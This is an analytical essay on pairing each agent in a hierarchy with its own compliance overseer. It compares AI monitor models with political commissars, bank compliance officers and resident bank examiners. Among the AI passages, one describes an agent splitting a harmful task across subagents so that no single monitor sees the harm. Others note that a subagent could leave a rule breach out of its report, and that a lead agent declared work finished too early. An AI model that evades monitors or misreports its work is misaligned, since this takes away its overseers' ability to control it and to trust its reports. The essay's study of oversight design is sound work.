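# The costs of pairing every agent in a hierarchy with its own compliance overseer

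## What it means to give every agent its own overseer

Pairing is a way to control a hierarchy by giving every member that takes actions an overseer whose only job is to check that the member follows the rules. Armies have done this with political commissars, officers whom a ruling party places beside military commanders. Banks do something close to it with compliance officers. Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do it with monitor models, other AI models that read an agent's actions or reasoning and flag or block violations.

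The *principal* is the person or body that the hierarchy works for and whose rules its members must follow, such as a government or a bank's board. An *agent* is a member, human or AI, that does the work. An *overseer* is a person or model that checks whether an agent follows the rules and does none of the work. In a *hierarchy*, every agent except the one at the top takes direction from one agent above it. Permissions also pass from each agent to the agents it directs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises that when an AI agent can create others, the new agents should generally hold only part of their creator's permissions.

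### Thirteen agents, thirteen overseers

For example, an office that pays a company's suppliers might have a coordinating agent directing three team leads, each directing three workers. That makes thirteen agents (1 + 3 + 9) and twelve lines of command. The company is the principal, and one of its rules is that no supplier may receive more than $10,000 in a day without the company's consent. The agents could be clerks or AI models.

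AI developers already build hierarchies of this shape on a larger scale. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one that Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, used to write a web browser. A root planner split the job among subplanners, and workers carried out the pieces. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents.

Pairing adds thirteen overseers to the payments office, bringing it to 26 members. It also adds thirteen links between overseer and agent, and thirteen reporting lines, since each overseer needs somebody to report to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building such systems, similarly counts a coordinator, a worker and a separate critic as three agents where one might be enough. It considers the extra overhead justified only if the task splits into parallel parts, a worker's errors are hard to reverse, or the work has to be better than a single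 agent can reliably produce. Payments probably meet the second condition, because money sent to the wrong account is hard to get back.

### Who checks the overseers

The thirteen new members can be careless or corrupt too. Giving each of them an overseer brings the office to 39 members and leaves the newest thirteen unchecked. With *k* layers of overseers, the office has 13(*k* + 1) members, and nobody oversees the thirteen in the last layer.

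In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) took up this regress. Letting each guard watch several others avoids the need for infinitely many guards, but the capacity for guarding may still run out. Hurwicz nonetheless thought the regress could stop, because voters can throw out officials who tolerate corruption below them and some guardians are honest. Guards can also watch each other in a circle: guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

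Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts the circle, because it gives each guard indirect control over the guard who watches him. The paper then works out what happens in a straight chain, where a new monitor checks each monitor in turn. Investigating costs something and does not always uncover wrongdoing that is there. A monitor who reports wrongdoing earns a reward *R*, and the accused pays a penalty *P*. The two can also strike a bargain in which the accused buys the monitor's silence. Silence is the better deal for the pair unless

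*R* ≥ *P* + *aQ*,

where *a* is the chance that the next monitor falsely accuses this one and *Q* is the penalty for that. So the reward has to be large. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse without looking. Only a penalty can deter that, and since the next monitor will catch only some of the fabrications, the penalty has to be larger than the reward. The next monitor's own reward must then be at least as large as that penalty, or he too will sell his silence. Rewards therefore grow from link to link without limit. If there is any cap on them, honest investigation fails at every link, including the first.

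The theorem describes a worst case, because it assumes that monitors have no scruples and that neighbours can always strike a bargain. It still suggests that adding more layers of the same kind of overseer will not solve the problem, and that the chain has to end with someone who has their own reason to be honest. In the payments office, the obvious candidate is the company.

The company can check its overseers without repeating their work. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count either. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob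 has to count to know which answer earns the wage. Airport security does much the same when it superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens.

The company could likewise tell a worker to submit a forbidden payment now and then, and see whether the overseer reports it. But the worker might warn the overseer, and Rahman concedes that the contract is vulnerable to this.

### Four choices that separate one design from another

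An overseer may have the authority to advise, veto or share the decision. An adviser can tell a worker that a payment looks wrong, but the worker may send it anyway. An overseer with a veto can stop the payment but has no say in what the worker does instead. An overseer who shares the decision must also sign the payment order, and can refuse until it is changed.

The same reviewer can hold different amounts of power. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared teams of AI agents in which a managing agent could only offer non-binding comments with teams in which it could force a worker to redo a task. The workers' roles, prompts, tools and models stayed the same. The comparison does not isolate the effect of authority, because the manager that could force a redo also read the team's whole shared record instead of only the latest output, and its team had up to fifteen steps instead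 of nine.

**Timing.** A check before an action can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for it. A check afterwards doesn't delay the agent, but it can't prevent harm, though it may still allow a repair. Timing also limits the overseer's authority, since it can't veto a payment that has already gone out. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a checkpoint that intercepts an AI agent's action and tests it against policy before it takes effect. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checks actions after they happen, but a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

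**Reporting line.** An overseer can report to its agent's superior or to a separate chain. If the overseers in the payments office report to the superior, each team lead hears from three workers and three overseers, and an overseer who finds a worker breaking the rules on the lead's orders has to report this to the lead. A separate chain avoids that but needs at least one more member, a head overseer who answers to the company. The coordinator has no superior inside the office, so its overseer has to report outside the line of command in either design.

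Pairing means that each agent has a dedicated overseer, which watches only that agent. Pooled overseers take the next case from any agent, so four of them might serve all thirteen agents. Under sampling, overseers check only some actions, ideally chosen unpredictably, as in a random audit. OpenAgentFlow uses a shared checkpoint, with one policy engine serving many agents that act through different channels.

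The three best-known kinds of overseer differ on all four choices.

| | Authority | Timing | Reporting line | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commissar | Shares the decision, where the role is strongest | Before an order takes effect | Separate political chain | Dedicated to one commander or unit |
| Compliance officer | Advises and reports, sometimes blocks | Before and after | Head of compliance, often unit management too | Placed in a business line, or pooled in a central unit |
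| Monitor model | Flags or blocks | Before or after | Staff of the company that runs the agents | Dedicated, pooled or sampled |

The entries for the compliance officer largely follow *Compliance functions* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision. Under the guidelines, compliance staff advise management, assess the risks of new products, test whether the bank is following the rules and report what they find. Staff inside a business unit may report to that unit's managers, provided they also report to the head of compliance. The guidelines also address the regress by having a separate internal audit function periodically review the compliance staff.

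Banks rarely give each employee their own compliance officer, because one officer normally serves a whole unit. The payments office would have perhaps one officer for each team. Strict pairing is easier with monitor models, because an operator can run one copy for each agent.

### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a violation that the overseer lets pass, such as a payment of $12,000 to one supplier without the company's consent. A *false alarm* is a permitted action that the overseer flags or blocks, such as an ordinary payment of $9,000. The miss rate is the share of violations that the overseer lets pass, and the false alarm rate is the share of permitted actions that it flags or blocks. Because permitted actions usually far outnumber violations, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms.

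Suppose each of the thirteen agents takes 100 actions a day, and 13 of the 1,300 actions are violations. Overseers who miss 2 of the 13 violations and wrongly flag 5% of the other 1,287 actions will raise about 75 flags a day, only 11 of them real. If the overseers can only advise, someone has to read the 64 false alarms, but if they can veto, they will also block 64 legitimate payments.

Neither rate means much without the other. An overseer who flags everything never misses, and one who flags nothing never raises a false alarm.

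### Overseers, managers and auditors

An overseer who reads a worker's actions directly does not depend on the worker's account of them. The company could instead leave the checking to team leads, who already look at their workers' results, but a team lead may see only what the workers report. In the experiments of *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), where AI agents handle cases under a bank's policy manual, the coordinating agent receives a written report from each subagent but no record of what the subagent saw or did. If a subagent broke a rule and left that out of its report, the coordinating agent could not distinguish it from one that followed the rule.

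The other difficulty is workload. An earlier version of Cursor's system had a single lead agent that planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged the results and judged whether the job was finished. It began to pause at random, stopped running its workers and declared the job complete too early. Lin attributed this to the agent having too many roles at once. This is a developer's diagnosis, not a controlled test, but it fits the usual reason for separating the person who directs the work from the one who checks it.

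Corporate governance makes a similar distinction. The *Three Lines Model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, has first-line managers lead and direct the work. Second-line staff, including compliance, support, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit. An overseer, as the term is used here, is a second-line role that checks the work but does not direct it.

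An auditor examines work only after it is done and takes no part in the decisions. The IIA defines the role more by independence than by timing, and says auditors should not provide assurance on activities for which they were recently responsible. It also holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. An overseer who sits beside an agent every day is less independent than an auditor but is present when the agent acts.

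### The case for pairing

The main advantage of pairing is the overseer's familiarity with its worker, which other assignments give up. After watching the same worker for months, a dedicated overseer knows which suppliers that worker normally pays and can spot an unusual payment even if it breaks no obvious rule. A pooled overseer reviews each case without that background. The Basel Committee makes the related point that a co-operative working relationship with business units should help compliance staff find risks early.

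When each agent is paired with its own overseer, an overseer sees every action. A random audit of one action in ten would leave a single violation unexamined nine times in ten, however skilled the auditor. Full coverage matters most when one violation can do lasting damage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the number of actions to review rises with the number of agents. Pairing keeps up with this growth by adding one overseer for each new agent.

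A shared checkpoint also makes agents wait behind one another. Cursor once gave its coding system an "integrator", a central quality-control agent that all work had to pass through. With hundreds of workers, it soon became a bottleneck, and the developers removed it. A worker with its own overseer waits only for its own check. Instead of trying pairing, Cursor let workers handle conflicts themselves and accepted a small, steady rate of errors.

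Cost is a weaker objection when the overseers are AI models than when they are clerks, since thirteen more clerks means thirteen more salaries. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that in a later version of the Cursor system, review costs much less than the work it audits. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests.

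There is less direct evidence that pairing beats the alternatives. *Enforcement Agents* (2025) placed zero, one or two supervising agents among simulated drones, some of them misbehaving, and let the supervisors step in and correct their peers. Across 90 simulations, one supervisor brought a partial recovery and two improved the results further. This favours placing overseers among the agents they supervise, but the experiment did not test giving every drone its own.

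Checking every action also doesn't catch every violation. Suppose three workers each pay $4,000 to the same supplier on the same day. The supplier has received $12,000, which breaks the rule, yet each worker's overseer has seen only one permitted payment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this, in which a coordinating agent gives each piece of a harmful task to a different subagent so that only the combined records reveal the harm. If a team lead ordered the three payments, the lead's overseer might notice the violation, but if the workers decided on them separately, none of the thirteen overseers could.

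## Dual command: the commander and the political commissar

An overseer has the most power when it shares its agent's decisions as an equal. In an army, this is called dual command, where a commander and an overseer hold joint authority over the same unit. The principal is the ruling party or its government, the agent is the commander, and the overseer is normally a political officer whose job is to keep the army loyal.

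Most Western armies follow the opposite principle, unity of command. One commander directs all the forces working towards an objective and answers for the result. In *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, the Singaporean officer Lim (2026) quotes the US Army's reason, which is that "diffusing responsibility otherwise creates misunderstandings during the stress of combat". Lim himself thinks Western armies have dismissed the commissar too quickly.

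### What a commissar could do in 1918

The Red Army took on commissars because it needed officers it did not trust. The Bolsheviks had just seized power in Russia and faced a civil war, and most of the people who knew how to run an army had served the tsar. In July 1918 the Fifth Congress of Soviets made it official policy to employ these "military specialists" under the supervision of commissars, as Trotsky's *Soviet Resolution on Military Matters* (1918) records.

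Leon Trotsky, who headed the new army, had already defined the commissar's job that April. Under the order reprinted in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (1918), a commissar received the same reports as the commander, was present for all the work and countersigned orders. An order from a Military Council, a body of commanders and commissars, had no force until at least one commissar signed it.

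By signing an order, the commissar vouched only that it had a military purpose and not a counter-revolutionary one. The commander alone was responsible for whether it was a good order. A commissar who thought it foolish could report his objection to the Military Council above, but he could countermand it only if he had grounds to believe that the commander's motives were counter-revolutionary.

Suppose a commander orders a regiment to give up a bridge. If the commissar merely thinks the bridge is worth holding, he has to let the order stand and complain to his superiors. If he thinks the commander is deliberately handing the bridge to the enemy, he can cancel the order. But a bad retreat and a treacherous one look much the same to somebody who can't judge tactics, so the rule depended on commissars being able to judge commanders' motives.

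Once the commissar had signed an order, he had to make sure the troops carried it out exactly. Trotsky threatened to dismiss and prosecute any commissar who knowingly tolerated disobedience. A separate All-Russian Bureau of Military Commissars coordinated the commissars' work and wrote their instructions.

On paper, the first commissars had a veto on one ground and the right to report on all others, which fell well short of equal command.

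### Five reversals in two decades

Trotsky expected the arrangement to be temporary. In 1919 he wrote, in a passage collected in *The Military Writings*, that thousands of commissars had gained military experience and that one person would eventually do both jobs. In an order of April 1923, published in the Revolutionary War Council of the Republic's *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* (1923), he explained that the army had two heads because revolutionaries did not know soldiering and military men "did not know, or did not want to know, about the revolution". He proposed training each to do the other's work until the two posts could merge. He denied wanting to subordinate the commissar to the commander. At least in the central supply and administrative offices, he also wanted to merge the posts because the army needed to cut staff.

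Trotsky's successor, Mikhail Frunze, began moving the army towards single command in 1924, and from 1925 this was official policy. According to *An Outline of Soviet Military Law*, the reorganisation reduced the commissar's role to political education. Practice seems to have lagged behind policy. The historian Alexander Hill, in *Of Horses and Men*, finds that in 1927 commanders often still had little authority over their men and were at the commissars' mercy.

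Commissars returned in May 1937, as Stalin's purge of the officer corps intensified. The decree restoring them appeared that month in the Council of People's Commissars of the USSR's *Collection of laws and regulations of the Workers' and Peasants' Government* (1937). Commissar and commander now ranked as equals, and both signed military orders.

This lasted three years. On 12 August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, which issued decrees on behalf of the Soviet legislature, abolished the 1937 statute (*Commissars Converted into Political Deputies*, 1940). It said that commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks and that commanders had grown stronger. The commander became the "absolute director of troops" and also took responsibility for political work, with help from a deputy. The decree did not mention the war with Finland, which had ended that March after heavy Soviet losses, but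 *An Outline of Soviet Military Law* treats the abolition as a consequence of that war, in which duplicated command was blamed for the chaos.

The commissars returned eleven months later, after Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. On 16 July the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, in *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941), put commissars into every regiment, division, staff and military school, and political instructors into companies, batteries and squadrons. It said that the war had made commanders' work more complicated and that political workers should help with the military side of it. This time it did not cite distrust of officers.

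The accompanying order went much further than Trotsky's. Under it, a commissar "equally with the commander carries full responsibility" for the unit's military tasks. Two people were now fully responsible for a failed attack, where in 1918 only one had been. The commissar also had to strengthen the commander's authority while keeping "rigid control" over whether the unit carried out the high command's orders. This duty of control suggests that the order was meant to do more than help overworked commanders.

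The last reversal came on 9 October 1942, when the Presidium abolished the military commissars. In *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), it traced the institution to "a certain distrust" of the officers of the civil war. It argued that a new generation of commanders had since proved its loyalty and skill in battle, so the original reason no longer applied. Keeping commissars could become "a drag on the improvement of the administration of troops", and it put the commissars themselves in "a false position". The Presidium did not explain the second phrase, which may have meant that a commissar answered for operations that somebody else had planned.

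From then on, responsibility for a unit's military and political life lay "wholly on commanders". The best prepared political officers could move into command posts. Others became deputy commanders for political matters, with ordinary military ranks, and now served under the commanders they had once overseen as equals.

### Victories and defeats under both systems

Timing alone doesn't show whether single command worked better. The Red Army began its counteroffensive at Stalingrad about six weeks after the 1942 decree restored single command, but it had also been under single command for ten months when Germany invaded in 1941.

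| Period | Command | The army's fortunes |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1925 | Commander and commissar | Victory in the civil war |
| 1925–1937 | Gradual move to a single commander | No major war |
| 1937–August 1940 | Commander and commissar | Purge of officers, costly war with Finland |
| August 1940–July 1941 | Single commander | Collapse of the frontier armies |
| July 1941–October 1942 | Commander and commissar | Enormous losses, successful defence of Moscow |
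| After October 1942 | Single commander | Stalingrad and the advance to Berlin |

The comparison is weak evidence because much else changed between these periods. The purge had removed many experienced officers before 1941, the invasion came as a surprise, and by late 1942 the surviving commanders had more than a year of practice.

There is also a selection problem, because governments tend to introduce commissars when they are worried about the army and withdraw them when they feel secure. Commissars would therefore coincide with poor performance even if they did no harm. The pattern has continued since the end of the Soviet Union. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* describes an expansion of political officers' role in the Russian army.

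Single battles are hard to interpret too. *Active Defense, South*, a chapter of a US Army history of the war, covers the Soviet defeat on the Kerch peninsula in Crimea in May 1942. General Kozlov commanded close to 300,000 troops there. Mekhlis, the army's chief political commissar, had joined him in March as the high command's representative. The Germans attacked on 8 May with a much smaller force. Two days later the high command ordered a withdrawal to a prepared line, but according to Marshal Vasilevskiy, the front's leaders took 48 hours to act and then organised the retreat badly. The Germans counted 170,000 prisoners.

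The fatal delay under Kozlov and Mekhlis is weaker evidence against dual command than it appears. Vasilevskiy blamed the leaders' incompetence, and nothing in the account establishes that the two men lost the 48 hours arguing. The Germans also had overwhelming air support, with more than 2,000 sorties on the first day. Mekhlis, as Moscow's envoy, was not a typical commissar either.

Sharing command did not stop Stalin from punishing people afterwards. Mekhlis lost his posts and was reduced in rank, and Kozlov, his chief of staff and his chief political officer were dismissed and demoted. It is harder to tell whether, on 10 May, either Mekhlis or Kozlov thought the retreat was his to order.

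### The Chinese army's party committees

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) adapted the Soviet model and still uses it. The PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, and its political officers exist to keep it that way. According to Lim, companies have political instructors, battalions have political directors, and regiments and larger units have political commissars. Squads and platoons have none, as the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* notes, so company commanders are the lowest-level commanders paired with a political officer.

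The main difference from the Soviet system of 1941 is that a committee makes the major decisions. In a regiment or larger unit, a party standing committee of five or six leading members handles daily leadership. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. The commander carries out the military part of the committee's decisions and the commissar the political part, which includes party discipline and political education.

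*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities*, a US Army assessment from December 2025, describes how a plan is approved under this system. The staff draft the plan and the party committee reviews it. The political officer then approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. If the two disagree about a major decision, the committee votes, and both are supposed to accept the result.

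The commander and the commissar report up separate chains. A brigade's commissar answers to the commissar at the next higher command, and superiors in each chain rate their own subordinates. It is less clear how much the commissar can affect the commander's career. Lim writes that the commissar gives the commander's superior input on the commander's performance. According to the US Army assessment, the commissar has no specific input into the evaluation but does report on the commander's loyalty. The practical difference may be small, since a report of disloyalty could presumably end a commander's career even if it were not part of the evaluation.

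Both accounts describe an emergency exception. When the committee has no time to meet, the commander may decide alone and report to it afterwards, so the committee checks the decision after the action rather than before. According to the US Army's account, the political officer may do the same.

Chinese political officers also prepare to command. In March 1988, during a clash with Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* replaced the captain and directed the fighting. The navy now examines its commissars on naval operations. This training fixes a weakness of the 1918 system, because a commissar who understands operations can better tell a foolish order from a treacherous one. It also gives the unit a spare commander. But a commissar who is running the battle is no longer an overseer in the sense used here, and nobody on the ship is checking him.

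Scholars dispute whether the two officers are really equals. Lim cites the scholar You Ji, who argues that political commissars have always been subordinate to commanders in practice, partly because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committees. Lim considers the evidence uncertain.

The party has had trouble with the overseers themselves. Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, reports that recent purges removed the head of the military's Political Work Department and the navy's political commissar. In July 2025 the PLA announced new rules for political officers but did not publish any of the 22 provisions. From 18 official articles about the rules, Tang infers that the central problem is personal relationships, including favouritism in appointments, more than financial corruption. This makes sense because political officers help decide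 who gets promoted and can trade that influence for favours.

The US Army assessment credits the system with keeping the army loyal, discouraging corruption and spotting soldiers' problems early. It lists slow decisions, conflict between the two leaders and too much weight on ideology as drawbacks. The assessment is an adversary's view, written to help American commanders fight the PLA, and it suggests exploiting tensions between commanders and political officers and slowing the committees' work. It cites no operation in which the need for consensus slowed a unit. Many of its Chinese sources date from 1995 to 2004, and China has not fought a large war since 1979, so there is little recent combat to learn from.

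### The case against dual command, and Lim's replies

Lim sets out the usual objections before answering them. As an argument, they go roughly like this:

1. Two officers who have to agree take longer to decide than one.
2. If two equals disagree, neither can settle the matter.
3. Subordinates may receive conflicting orders.
4. Each officer may go along with a decision he doubts, because the other shares the blame.

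The conclusion is that a unit with two heads will fight worse than a unit with one.

Lim accepts that two people decide more slowly than one but doubts that this usually matters. Urgent decisions come mainly during active hostilities, and many other military decisions would benefit from more thought. Western commanders already consult their staff and senior enlisted advisers before deciding. I think this comparison is weaker than it looks, because a commander who consults can stop whenever he likes, while one who needs consent must wait for it. Urgent decisions are also the ones an army most needs to get right, even if they are rare.

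The emergency exception helps Lim's case more, since it removes the second signature when time is short. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an emergency, and Lim concedes that the definition may be too ambiguous for a smooth switch. A commander who fears that the committee will later reject his judgement may wait for the vote anyway.

Deadlock is a more serious problem because it favours whoever prefers to do nothing. If a captain wants to attack, the commissar wants to wait and neither can overrule the other, the ship waits. Requiring both to consent therefore prevents some necessary attacks as well as some reckless ones.

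Lim answers that armies can agree in advance on how to resolve disputes, and that healthy disagreement exposes errors a lone commander would miss. Both points are reasonable, but any procedure for settling disputes gives somebody the final decision, so the first point gives up the equality that defines dual command. In 1918 the commander's military judgement stood unless a higher council intervened, and in China the committee votes. Lim's ideal political officer ranks one below the commander and is ultimately subordinate to him. Lim finds a similar relationship in *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the Chinese navy co-produced, in which the commissar takes the captain aside to advise him and the captain decides.

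So Lim's article is a better defence of senior political advisers than of dual command. An adviser can also catch errors, as long as he and the commander don't tend to make the same ones.

Lim's remedy for conflicting orders is to put formal decisions in writing. This should work for a plan that the staff prepare over several days. It helps less with orders that officers shout or radio during a fight, although under the emergency exception those should come from one person.

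Lim is least helpful on shared blame. He compares the two officers to a father and mother, and suggests that a child does better with two parents despite the risk of quarrels. The analogy assumes that a military unit resembles a family in this respect, which is what he needs to show. Trotsky's 1918 order contains a better answer. It divided responsibility, so that the commander answered for an order's military merits and the commissar vouched for its motive. The 1941 order abandoned that division. We would need psychological experiments, not military regulations, to tell whether people make less effort when they share a duty.

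Critics also object that a commander whose career depends on a political officer's reports may protect himself at the unit's expense and avoid anything unusual. Lim replies that Western commanders already work under restrictions from military lawyers and foreign policy advisers, whom the US State Department assigns to senior commanders. But these people only advise. As the US Army assessment points out, specialists such as legal advisers do not share command authority, so their example supports appointing a political adviser but not a second commander.

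Lim would also place political officers only at brigade or regiment level and above, at least at first. A company commander ordered to seize a hill needs less political guidance than an admiral deciding whether to send a carrier group into an adversary's waters. Most commanders would therefore not be paired with a political officer, whereas the Chinese army assigns one to every company.

### What the statistics cover

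Good quantitative evidence would settle more of this than analogies can, but there is little of it. None of the quantitative work described here isolates the effect of commissars on how well an army fights.

The nearest study is Lyall and Zhukov's *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (2025), which covers 1,048 Soviet divisions between June 1941 and May 1945. They counted the secret police and counter-intelligence officers in each division, whose work included catching and punishing deserters. They compared those numbers with the division's monthly losses and medals, using separate baselines for each unit, battle and month. In an average division, doubling the number of these officers was associated with about two fewer missing soldiers and about three more deaths a month. The share of soldiers who received medals for valour, the study's measure of initiative, was also 0.34 percentage points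 lower.

That fits the worry that close watching makes soldiers obedient but cautious. But it is only indirect evidence about commissars, because Lyall and Zhukov deliberately excluded political officers from their count. The officers they counted could shoot people, which is a very different threat from a bad report. There was only about one such officer for every 1,376 troops, which is nothing like pairing. The secret police also sent more officers to units where they expected soldiers to flee, and the statistical controls may not fully remove that bias.

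Matthews (2022), in *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, studied how political officers affect coups rather than battles. Across dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, Matthews found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts, but they were of little use against a coup already under way. Matthews's explanation is that they are scattered among the units and report upwards, so they are well placed to notice a plot but have no force of their own to fight one. For a ruler who mainly fears his own generals, preventing coup attempts may be reason enough to accept some loss of speed in battle, though nobody has measured that loss.

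## Compliance officers and inspectors placed inside the organisation

An embedded compliance officer has a commissar's duty to watch and report, but doesn't share command. Suppose a bank's trading desk wants to sell a complicated new bond to small pension funds. The desk's compliance officer can warn that these customers aren't allowed to buy it, and can report the desk to the head of compliance if it goes ahead. If the bank requires her approval for new products, she also has a veto. Whether or not she has a veto, the head of the desk answers for the bond if it loses money.

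A compliance officer who can only advise never causes a deadlock, but the traders she oversees can ignore her. A trader who overrules compliance needs a good explanation only if something goes wrong, whereas a Soviet commander in 1938 needed his commissar's signature on a military order.

### The three lines of defence

Banks usually place the compliance officer in the second of the "three lines of defence". Firms began using this scheme in the early 2000s, and it spread after the 2008 financial crisis, according to FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by a standards body that financial firms run. The Institute of Internal Auditors codified the scheme in 2013 and renamed it the Three Lines Model in 2020.

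In the bond example, the sales staff and their managers are the first line. They take the risk and also have to check that each customer is eligible. The compliance officer, the second line, tests a sample of the sales and challenges any that look wrong. Internal audit, the third line, might test a year later whether the first two lines' checks would have caught a bad sale.

The board is accountable for making these arrangements work. Under the early version of the scheme, the heads of second-line units could approach the board directly, without going through the chief executive. This access matters most when the chief executive wants a sale to go ahead.

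In practice, the lines are hard to keep separate. FMSB reports disputes over who owned and carried out particular controls, and too much duplicated checking. Some larger firms have added a "control office" between the first and second lines, known as line 1.5 or 1B, to help business staff manage their risks. FMSB warns that splitting a line can dilute responsibility. A salesperson might assume that the control office has checked the pension fund's eligibility, while the control office leaves it to compliance. These warnings are based on discussions among member firms, not measurements, so they don't establish how often an extra layer does harm.

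FMSB would rather have compliance staff contribute early than object late. This should save time, since it's easier to change a bond before the desk has promised it to customers. But an officer who helped design the bond may find it harder to admit later that it breaks the rules.

### Examiners with desks inside the bank

The bank pays everyone in the three lines and can dismiss them, so none of them is well placed to stop a violation that the board wants. The examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks are better placed because a public agency employs them.

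The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is the main supervisor of national banks. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That averages 36 examiners per bank. Some work on the bank's premises and others in OCC offices. An examiner-in-charge leads each team, and smaller groups within it follow particular risks, such as trading or consumer protection. The team watches the bank as a whole, so individual bankers are not paired with their own examiners.

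The main reason for working on site is access. Federal law requires a full on-site examination of each bank at least every twelve months, but the bank has time to prepare for an annual visit. Resident examiners don't have to wait for one. The OCC (2014) described them as having unrestricted, real-time access to the bank's information systems and being able to question its managers immediately in person.

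Resident examiners have more power behind them than a compliance officer does, though they don't run the bank. If they find a significant problem, they send the board and senior managers a written "Matter Requiring Attention". For the most severe problems, the OCC can order the bank to stop a practice or take control of the bank away from its managers. At least two members of the team review written conclusions before the bank receives them, so winning over one examiner may not be enough to sway the team.

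### Beim's study of the New York Fed

The danger of this arrangement is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many Wall Street banks, asked David Beim to work out what the New York Fed should learn from the financial crisis. Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former investment banker, spent the summer working with eight of its senior vice presidents.

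The study found that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and were less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Many staff were afraid to speak up. Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process" (quoted in American Banker, 2017). The study was confidential, but a commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis subpoenaed and published it.

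In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), Beim told a Senate subcommittee that people use "capture" to mean two things. In the strong form, regulators give companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. In the weak form, regulators fail to enforce rules that companies dislike. He had found a great deal of the weak form, but no evidence that the New York Fed put the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

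Beim gave several reasons for this timidity. Examiners who want promotion avoid disagreeing with their colleagues. Many also hope for a better-paid job at a bank. Few go to the bank they supervised, but regulators and bankers form a community in which an examiner's reputation spreads.

One of Beim's explanations is that regulators can demand all the data they like, but they need bankers to explain what the data mean. In 1979 he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust and began dealing in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. About a year later, New York Fed officials asked him to explain them. He spent several hours doing so, but their understanding was still elementary compared with that of bankers who dealt in swaps full time. Beim argued that bankers explain more to people who are easy to work with. An examiner who confronts a bank may therefore lose the help she needs to understand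 it.

Only some of this depends on where the examiner works. An examiner who works outside the bank can still want a job at one, and she needs the bankers' explanations at least as much. Beim therefore proposed changing employment law rather than moving examiners. The existing law, as he described it, barred senior examiners for one year from working for the bank they had examined. He wanted to bar all officers of bank regulators from working for any bank for three years. This would reduce the temptation of a future job, but not the need for bankers' explanations. GAO also cautions that too many limits on later careers can shrink the pool of people willing to be regulators.

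Beim studied a whole institution after a crisis. The study didn't compare examiners who worked inside banks with those who worked elsewhere, so it can't show how much deference comes from working inside a bank.

### A plan to move the examiners out

The OCC's plan to move its examiners out of banks came from a different review. In 2013 the head of the OCC asked a small group, mainly current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, to assess the agency's work. In a report published that December (OCC, 2013), the group recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices, partly because of the familiar worry that examiners who stay at one bank for years grow too close to its middle managers.

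The reviewers were just as concerned that an examiner who has spent years at one bank has little to compare its controls with, and may assume they are adequate. Suppose a bank takes three days to notice that a trader has exceeded a limit. An examiner who has worked at four other banks, where it takes an hour, will see a problem, but one who knows only that bank will think three days is normal. Resident examiners also talked less to OCC colleagues at other banks. The banks told the reviewers that they wanted to hear more about how their competitors managed risk.

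An examiner who works closely with one bank therefore learns more about that bank but less about how banks normally operate. This is a drawback in addition to the examiner's sympathy for the bank. Similarly, a dedicated overseer in the payments office would know which suppliers her worker normally pays, but might not know that no other worker pays them.

In May 2014 the OCC agreed to reduce the number of examiners on site over time, though not the number assigned to each bank. It would expand a central group of experts from 21 to 100, partly by drawing on the resident teams. It would also rotate large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks.

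When the reviewers returned in 2016, most examiners assigned to a single large bank still had their desks there. The share working in OCC offices had risen significantly, but mainly because of the new central experts (OCC, 2016). The reviewers urged the agency to redouble its efforts.

Schroeder (2017), in *U.S. Comptroller Halts Plan to Remove In-House Bank Examiners*, reported on 6 December 2017 that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had dropped its plan to move examiners out of the banks. Joseph Otting, a former banker in his second week as head of the OCC, called the plan impractical. According to American Banker, the agency cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the burden of travelling to and from the banks. Otting also argued that rotating examiners already protected against capture. By then 517 examiners were working inside banks, up from 430 in 2015, although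 their share of the agency's large-bank staff had stayed at about 65%.

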